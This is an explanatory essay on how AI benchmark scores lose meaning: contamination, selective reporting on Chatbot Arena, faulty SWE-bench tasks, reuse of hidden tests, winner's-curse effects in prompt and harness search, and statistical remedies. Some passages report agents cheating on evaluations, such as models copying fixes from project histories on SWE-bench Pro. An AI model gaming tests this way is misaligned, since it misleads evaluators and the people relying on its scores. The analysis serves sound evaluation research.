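Readers can't judge any of this from a single pass rate. CAISI discovered that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators were running it without, and it found this out only by reading transcripts that they had posted. Published transcripts had also allowed outsiders to check how far a leak in the benchmark's project histories had affected its leaderboard. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks if the rest must stay private. A report on an agent's score should at least include:

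- the harness, the network access and the exact rules in the prompt;
- the results for a do-nothing submission and for the reference solutions;
- how reviewers looked for cheating, and how often they miss it or raise false alarms;
- the number of attempted and successful cheats at each level of difficulty;
- the score with cheated runs counted as failures and as successes, with margins of error.

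An evaluation report should also say who could change or block its findings. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review didn't alter its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

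## How does a public benchmark wear out, and what slows it?

A sealed environment and a protected grader can keep a single test run honest. But developers use a public benchmark for years, and over that time its scores can lose their meaning in four ways even if every run is clean:

- Contamination spreads as the items and their answers circulate online.
- Developers train for the kinds of task in the benchmark. The ability they build may be real, but a high score becomes weaker evidence about everything else.
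- Developers test many variants in private and publish only the best score.
- The world changes. A question about tax law can acquire a new right answer, and programmers move on to other tools.

No single remedy addresses all four problems. New items of the same type stop models from scoring well on memorised answers but still reward narrow training, while requiring developers to publish every score does not reduce contamination.

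A benchmark can also stop being useful because models have really improved at the task it measures. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 popular benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. High saturation was only modestly more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old.

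### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

In 2025, selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, became a public dispute. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena (now Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote.

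In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some providers tested anonymous variants before a release without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

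Suppose a provider submits K equally good variants, and luck in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of s points. The best score will then exceed the true one by about 0.6s on average for K = 2, 1.5s for K = 10, 2.0s for K = 27 and 2.2s for K = 50. Nobody in the dispute denies this effect, but estimates of its size differ widely:

| Source | Variants tested | Average gain | Standard deviation this implies |
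|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' simulation | 20 | about 50 points | 27 |
| LMArena's simulation | 50 | about 11 points | 5 |
| Simulation on 4,676 Arena contests | 27 | 32 to 56 points | 16 to 28 |

The first row is uncertain because a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants. The last row comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), where the gain depended on how the evaluation was set up. Luck should matter less on the live leaderboard, because that paper's sample was small and a typical model has 3,464 votes when it joins the leaderboard.

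LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It argues that helping a provider find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive.

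The distinction is sound, but if the votes from private testing still count, new votes reduce the bias from luck but don't remove it. After 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original bias would remain, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points. And a variant that really is better at winning votes may not be better at anything else. The Llama 4 model that Meta entered was not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised for human preference. That version would have kept its high score as new votes came in.

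Singh and colleagues also tested the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. This means a provider can gain several places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

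The leaderboard also gives providers training data, because a provider that hosts its own model sees every prompt users send to it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. When that share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tests. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard. The size of the gain may well differ there, but some gain is likely because the live prompts are of the same kind.

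Singh and colleagues asked for permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's rules of April 2026 include neither. Providers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. But since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that providers tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. A provider that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the released model.

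Readers can't see how many variants a provider tried, so they can't subtract a fixed correction from its claimed lead. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) proposes asking how many hidden variants the provider could have tested before luck alone would explain the lead. Roughly, if the lead is 25 points and the standard deviation is 10, luck would produce a lead that large on average only if the provider had tested about 100 equally good variants.

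Similar models tend to get the same items right, which reduces the gain further. If the scores of every pair of variants have correlation ρ, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The paper reports a correlation of 0.46 in one analysis, which would cut the gain by about a quarter, and 0.92 in another, which would cut it by almost three quarters. It concludes that hidden selection threatens only a small subset of otherwise clear leads.

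### SWE-bench Verified and Pro in 2026

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified wore out partly through contamination, but it also had faults from the start. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, then keeping 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

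OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests came from a change that fixed three.

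The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 362 problems outside the hard group may also contain faults.

To look for contamination, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 wasn't giving the answers away. Each of the three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

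The two defects made each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model will probably fail unless it remembers the name from the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of the Django web framework had introduced the parameter the tests required. The faulty problems therefore rewarded memory more than skill. The questioning shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

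OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

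*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher, but much of the difference may arise because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figure is about 25%.

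If that 25% were impossible, no model could honestly score above 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so either some of those tasks can be passed or some models had help. Cursor's sealed rerun suggests help played a part. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

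A test that rejects correct code has been wrong since the benchmark's release, so it is a fault rather than wear. But such faults matter more as models improve. If a model fails 300 of Verified's 500 problems, the 82 problems known to be faulty can account for at most 27% of its failures. If it fails only 95, they could account for up to 86%. The benchmark would then seem to have worn out even if it had not changed.

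Faulty tests and exposed items also need different remedies. Evaluators can repair a faulty test and rescore the stored answers, but they have to replace exposed items because they can't remove a learned solution from a model.

### Reusing a hidden test

Evaluators can prevent memorisation by keeping the items secret, but each score they release still reveals a little about the answers. The competition site Kaggle therefore splits its hidden items into two parts. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and Kaggle uses the other only for the final ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this design and the gradual loss of secrecy it guards against.

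In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed how a competitor could exploit the leak without building a model. On a hidden test with 2,000 yes-or-no items, the competitor submits 2,000 sets of random answers, keeps the roughly half that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer on each item. The kept sets are right, by luck, on about 50.9% of the items on average. Combining them adds up these small advantages, so the majority answers score about 71%, though the same method would score 50% on any other test.

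Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, which releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Even with no margin, only about eight of the 2,000 random submissions would set a new record, and a vote among those eight would score roughly 55%. With a margin of 3 points, the displayed score would probably change only once or twice.

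Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the leading score after k submissions on n items is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even ten times as many submissions barely raise this limit. But the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

More detailed leaderboards lose some of this protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulates a leaderboard that reports the best score so far under many different weightings of the items. A submission that sets no overall record can still be the best under some weighting, so an attacker learns something from far more submissions. As the number of submissions grew, the error on this leaderboard increasingly exceeded the error on an ordinary one.

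The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year as the Ladder, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The developer therefore learns about the hidden data mainly when a result has failed to generalise, and the method allows only a limited number of such answers. It works best when the training and test data come from the same source, which they rarely do for language models.

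Reusing a test set has often done less damage in practice than these attacks suggest. After a decade of reuse of the original ImageNet test set, classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on a rebuilt version. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Competitors normally submit serious models, not random answers, and models with similar designs make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score.

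This evidence is less reassuring for small tests. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had a true score of 50%, the luckiest would score about 69%. This exaggerates the danger, because real entries are neither independent nor equally good. Still, with 2,000 tasks instead of 100, the same lucky gain would fall from 19 points to about 4.

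### Can a test reward abilities that it doesn't list?

The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect the answers, but a developer can still train only for the kinds of task in the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, analyses this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The game has N possible tasks, each weighted by how much it matters to society. The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then trains a model to get the highest expected score. But the evaluator wants the model to have a high weighted average score over all N tasks.

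Suppose people care equally about mathematics, coding and law, but the evaluator has no law tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer knows that law won't count and has no reason to train for it. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed published list with a gap, there are some tasks and weights under which the model that scores best is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, and in practice training on coding may also help with law.

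If the evaluator keeps its task list private and draws one task at random, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might come up. If it thinks law might come up, it will train for law, even though the evaluator has no law task. The evaluator benefits because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. This protection fails if the developer correctly guesses which tasks are missing.

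Truong and colleagues limit how much society can lose compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's probability, as the developer estimates it, and its weight in what matters. If mathematics, coding and law matter equally but the developer gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, TV is about 0.13 and the loss is at most about 0.53B.

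A single task makes a very noisy test, so the evaluator would prefer to draw k tasks per round and average them. If scores on individual tasks have variance s², the variance of the average is about s²/k. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. For a developer that knows all N tasks and begins with beliefs that match their importance, the limit after t rounds is

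loss ≤ 4B × kt/(kt + N).

The fraction is the weight that the developer gives to the tasks it has seen, when its starting beliefs count for as much as N observations. With N = 1,000:

| Rounds completed | Limit on the loss, 20 tasks per round | Limit on the loss, 100 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08B | 0.36B |
| 3 | 0.23B | 0.92B |
| 4 | 0.30B | 1.14B |
| 16 | 0.97B | 2.46B |
| 17 | 1.01B | 2.52B |

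The loss cannot exceed B, because no two models differ by more than B on any task. The formula is therefore informative only while kt is below N/3, or 333 tasks here. That allows 16 rounds of 20 tasks or 3 rounds of 100. Using fewer tasks per round allows more rounds but makes each score less precise. If s is 40 percentage points, the standard error of a score is about 9 points with 20 tasks and 4 points with 100.

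After that point, the formula gives no guarantee, but the actual loss may still be small. In the paper's simulation, based on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the evaluator could test only four of eight skills. The loss grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round, but it never went much above 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the evaluator kept adding tasks to fill the gaps in its list, the loss peaked and then fell. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the theory's consistency more than it predicts how companies behave.

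The paper also gives a formula for the best k, the number of tasks per round, but it is harder to recommend because it treats a unit of variance as being as bad as a unit of loss. With N = 1,000, s = 0.4 and an evaluator that corrects a tenth of its task distribution each round, the formula gives a k of about 4. The standard error would then be 20 percentage points, far too large to rank similar models.

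Secrecy has other drawbacks. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. Outsiders couldn't check a private benchmark for broken tasks, a loss of accountability that Truong and colleagues acknowledge. The developer may also see the private questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the company's servers when the model runs there. And evaluators tend to fill gaps slowly. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

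### Linking old and new versions

Other benchmarks publish their items but keep replacing them. LiveBench adds questions based on recent sources every month. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests along with their release dates, so evaluators can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training ended. Replacing items helps with contamination and outdated items, but it doesn't stop developers from training for the format, because new contest problems look much like old ones.

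Replacing items makes scores from different versions hard to compare. If the new items are easier, a new model can score higher without being any better. The safest solution is to run the old models on the new version, but companies often withdraw old models. Evaluators can instead keep some items in both versions and use them to link the two sets of scores.

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, make this link precise. In the simplest one,

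chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an item in place of the second competitor. In an invented example, model A took last year's version and model B took this year's:

| | Items in both versions | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | not tested |
| Model B | 70% | 60% |

For simplicity, let the shared items have difficulty 0 and the new items have one common difficulty. A's skill is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and B's is 0.85. B's 60% on the new items implies their difficulty is 0.44, so A would have scored only about 49% on them. Someone who compared A's 60% on the old items with B's 60% on the new ones would miss B's 11-point improvement over A on the new items.

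But B may instead have memorised some of the shared items, since they are the oldest in the test. If B is no more skilled than A, the new items are no harder than the shared ones, and the apparent progress comes from contamination. Running A on the new items would distinguish the two explanations, since A should score about 49% if B has improved and 60% if it hasn't. If A is no longer available, the link is trustworthy only if the shared items have stayed secret. It also needs several hundred of them, because with 100 items chance could explain a 10-point difference.

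Arena, a leaderboard based on votes, can compare a new model with an old one even if the two have never been matched directly, by using their results against shared opponents. These indirect comparisons weaken when models stop appearing in the contests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators had officially retired only 47.

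The prompts change as well. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had converted into contests partway through. These conversations had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Their voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to its scoring formula, but the mix of prompts had still changed, so a model's score could change even if the model had not.

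A new scoring rule can have the same effect. Arena's leaderboard for agents used to measure how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, which gave no credit to models that rarely failed. On 12 October 2026 Arena replaced this with the number of failures per command, and many models changed rank. Arena said it would publish earlier scores recalculated under the new rule, which would let readers separate changes in the models from changes in the measure.

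## How should one choose between configurations when scores are noisy?

Changing the scoring rule or the harness can reorder a leaderboard even when no model has changed. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. Astra got 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features OpenAI designed (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other companies' models. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one.

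Weaker models' scores depend heavily on the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with four harnesses on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and its average score ranged from 4.6 to 38.2 out of 100. Because scores can vary this much, developers try many prompts, harnesses and checkpoints and keep whichever scores best. This exposes them to the winner's curse, in which the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

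### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Suppose a developer tests K rewrites of a prompt on the same n items. The rewrites' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s around their average, and luck adds an independent error with standard deviation e to each measured accuracy. Independent variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). If everything is normally distributed, the best of K scores lies on average k_K standard deviations above the mean, where k_K is about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. Therefore

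average measured lead = k_K × √(s² + e²),

and only the share s²/(s² + e²) of it is real. This is the same fraction as in regressional Goodhart. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive both results.

The error shrinks as the number of items grows, with e² = v/n. Here v is half the variance of the item-by-item difference between two rewrites. If one rewrite is right and the other wrong on about 10% of items, v is about 0.05. Luck that affects all the rewrites equally moves their scores together and doesn't affect the comparison between them. With s = 2 percentage points and v = 0.05:

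| Rewrites tried | Items | Average measured lead | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 64 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 256 | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 points | 1.2 points |

Testing 4 rewrites on 64 items takes 256 evaluations, the same as testing 16 rewrites on 16 items. Either way, the selected rewrite is actually about 1.2 points better than average, but its measured lead is three times as large with 16 items as with 64. A small selection set can therefore be reasonable for choosing a rewrite, even though its scores are useless for reporting progress.

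The lead in this formula is over the average rewrite, which may be worse than the current prompt. If the rewrites are on average 5 points worse than the current prompt, the highest-scoring of 4 rewrites tested on 16 items will typically seem 1.1 points better but actually be 4.3 points worse.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Self-improvement loops repeat this kind of choice many times. A model proposes changes to its own prompt, tools or program, tests them on a small set of tasks, and keeps a change if the score rises. Hu and Tang studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model saw the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four rewrites. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600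 items to measure how good each instruction really was.

The first rewrite often helped, because the loops started from a one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on model and task. Hu and Tang compared the best rewrite's lead on 16 items with its lead on other items, and found that between 1% and 51% of the lead remained. The formula's estimate of this share was off by 0.064 on average across nine settings and several set sizes. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes a normal distribution, in which such extremes are very rare.

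Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the runs for their main study. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set. When the loops had only 16 items to select on, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' reported scores rose by 12.5 points, while their held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began.

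Larger selection sets also produced better instructions on TREC. The held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K there was no clear difference, but there was little improvement to compare, since no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

An obvious remedy is to demand a larger lead before accepting a change. For a single round on fresh items with independent errors, Hu and Tang show that the best threshold is

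−μ × e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change. If rewrites are on average 1 point worse than the current instruction, and s and v are as in the table, the threshold is 7.8 points with 16 items and 0.5 with 256. But in complete runs with 16 items, none of the stricter rules did better overall than keeping whatever scored higher:

- A rule calibrated on a pilot run, which estimated μ and s, finished 2.1 points behind, with a standard error of 1.1.
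- Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2.
- On TREC, a significance test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 points of held-out gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The first two deficits could be due to chance, so these rules may be no worse than simple acceptance. The significance test clearly rejected many useful changes.

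One possible reason is that the loops kept reusing the same items. Suppose the current instruction is right 60% of the time but, by luck, got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A challenger then needs 13 to replace it, even if the challenger is truly better. This luck already acts as a strict threshold, so adding another makes the loop too cautious. Hu and Tang found some support for this explanation. When the current instruction had itself won an earlier round, newly accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model that assumes fresh items. However, they did not isolate the cause.

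Hu and Tang found the same overstatement outside their own loops when they tested GEPA, which improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but its real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. In longer runs, GEPA's real gain on TREC was almost the same with 16 items (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0), probably because the smaller validation set let it try 91 programs instead of 9. MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a largely fixed set of instructions, got no such advantage from a small validation set. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256.

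A developer can keep a small selection set and still get an unbiased estimate of the gain by scoring the first and latest instructions on items not used for selection. In Hu and Tang's loops, doing this with 64 items added about a tenth to the cost of the search, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so measuring an improvement of a few points takes several hundred items.

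### Estimating how well a tuning method works

A developer may also want to know how well a method of tuning works, for instance whether to pay for an automatic search or leave the default prompt alone. The score of one lucky winner is poor evidence for this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN:

1. Run the search, then freeze a shortlist of the configurations it kept.
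2. Take a pool of items that the search never used and split it at random into two parts.
3. Score the shortlist on one part, and give each configuration a weight that rises with its score.
4. Score the shortlist on the other part, and average these scores using the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits of the same pool, and average the results. Zhang and colleagues used ten splits.
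6. Estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different pool by randomly changing how much each item counts.

Each item can change both the weights in step 3 and the scores in step 4, so the bootstrap has to account for both effects. SIREN estimates them from the existing scores, without repeating the search. It also changes an item's importance in the same way for every system, which keeps comparisons between them fair.

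Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the shortlist's highest score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. This comparison makes reporting the highest score look worse than it is, because the reference value depends on SIREN's own weighting. Each configuration's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1, so two configurations that score 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The weighted average is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, which the best configuration should beat.

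Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimates with the performance they were meant to predict. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The better argument for SIREN is that its intervals are more reliable. In simulations with nearly tied configurations, they contained the right value at least 93.7% of the time, while intervals based on always picking the top scorer did so as little as 89.8% of the time.

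SIREN's guarantees assume that the search has finished and the shortlist is fixed. They don't cover the possibility that rerunning the search would produce a different shortlist, or an open-ended search that keeps generating candidates. They also don't directly apply to a developer who will deploy only the top scorer, because a small change in the data can then switch the choice completely. That developer can score the chosen configuration on fresh items instead.

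### Searching for a better harness

Developers now automate the search for harnesses as well as prompts. In harness evolution, an agent reads the logs of earlier runs, rewrites the harness, tests it and repeats. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations of this method for not comparing it with using the same amount of computation on extra attempts at each task, and for reporting results on the tasks used for the search.

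Wang and colleagues tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Every method except the single attempt could use up to five rounds. The table shows the average share of tasks solved. For the first column, the agents had no access to the tests that graded their work. For the second, they got feedback from the tests, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

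| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Trying several times did at least as well as rewriting the harness. The gains in the second column also exaggerate what any of these methods would achieve in use, where nobody has the grader's tests. On a typical attempt, rather than the best of five, the shared harness solved 69.7%, hardly more than the starting harness. Small differences in the table mean little, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other with the same starting harness.

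Wang and colleagues tested whether an improved harness would help on new tasks. They searched on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search. This is good evidence that the large gains others had reported on the tasks they searched on do not carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that the search found no improvement at all, because a test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points and 10 tasks are far too few to pick the best harness reliably.

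Harness search did help on long games. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could only refine its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compared successive frames of a game. The gains were smaller on five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 rose from 45.9 to 49.8.

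Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit this method because they are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. But the agents rewrote the harness separately for each game while playing it. The results show that an agent can adapt its tools to a task when it gets frequent scores, but not that it can find a harness that works on other tasks.

### Filtering out shortcuts

A search can also improve a harness by fitting it to the benchmark. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to prevent this by restricting which changes the search can keep. An AI critic rejects any edit that contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The search also limits how many edits it combines, requires extra computing costs to bring a matching gain, and rejects a harness that scores below the best so far by more than the usual variation between runs. They searched on 120 legal tasks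 with Claude Opus 4.8 and then tested the results elsewhere:

| Harness | Tasks used in the search | New tasks from the same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Restricted search | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted search won on its own tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. The two searches differed little on new tasks from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues' objection about budgets still applies, because the restricted search's harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting one. But extra computing can't explain its advantage over the unrestricted search, whose harness used even more.

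Held-out tasks can miss such shortcuts, as held-out X-rays did in the pneumonia study. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that tells the agent to look for units there may fail on documents with a different layout.

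CHASE uses one AI agent to improve the harness and another to look for changes in presentation that make the improvement disappear. The second agent might change the format of search results, for example, but it can't change the questions, answers or evidence. If a change removes much of the gain on fresh tasks, every later harness has to keep its gain under that change too. In the first round on OfficeQA, one harness scored 8.2 points above the starting harness, but 5.1 points below it when the search results came in another format.

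Zhu and colleagues also built a synthetic accounting benchmark with known shortcuts that they could remove. The starting harness relied heavily on the shortcuts, solving 81.9% of the original tasks but only 15.2% with the shortcuts removed. A rival method, HarnessEvolve, raised these scores by 11.7 and 3.0 points respectively, while CHASE raised them by 5.3 and 23.1. CHASE's harness still relied heavily on the shortcuts, solving 87.2% of the original tasks but only 38.3% without them.

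The evidence from real software repairs is weaker, because there were only 21 test tasks and the margins of error around the two methods' scores overlap almost entirely. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, changing the format of the bug reports and tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's only from 11.4 to 10.5.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can first run the current configuration several times to see how much its score varies. Knowing this also helps in choosing a benchmark. In 2025 Heineman and colleagues proposed judging benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how widely a benchmark separates models with how much one model's score fluctuates between neighbouring training checkpoints. A similar calculation works for configurations. If their true scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise has a standard deviation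 of 3, the ratio is 2. On another benchmark the figures might be 3 and 1, giving a ratio of 3. The winner's-curse formula implies that 80% of the best configuration's measured lead is real on the first benchmark and 90% on the second, even though the first spreads the scores more widely.

The next step is to test every configuration on the same items. Suppose A gets 360 of 500 items right and B gets 340. If they had taken different sets of 500 items, the margin of error on A's 4-point lead would be ±5.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If instead they took the same items, and A alone was right on 35 and B alone on 15, the margin would shrink to ±2.7 points, since the items on which they agree give no reason to prefer either. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur about 0.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Hu and Tang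 used as one of their stricter acceptance rules.

The significance test is more useful for deciding what to claim than which configuration to keep. If two configurations cost the same and there was no earlier reason to prefer either, the one with the higher score is the better bet, even when the difference isn't significant.

Agents also need several runs per task, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose each of two configurations succeeds 90% of the time on half of 100 tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. If they find the same tasks hard, the margins of error on the difference between them are:

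| Runs per task | Different tasks for each configuration | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| 3 | ±12.1 points | ±4.8 points |
| 10 | ±11.4 points | ±2.6 points |

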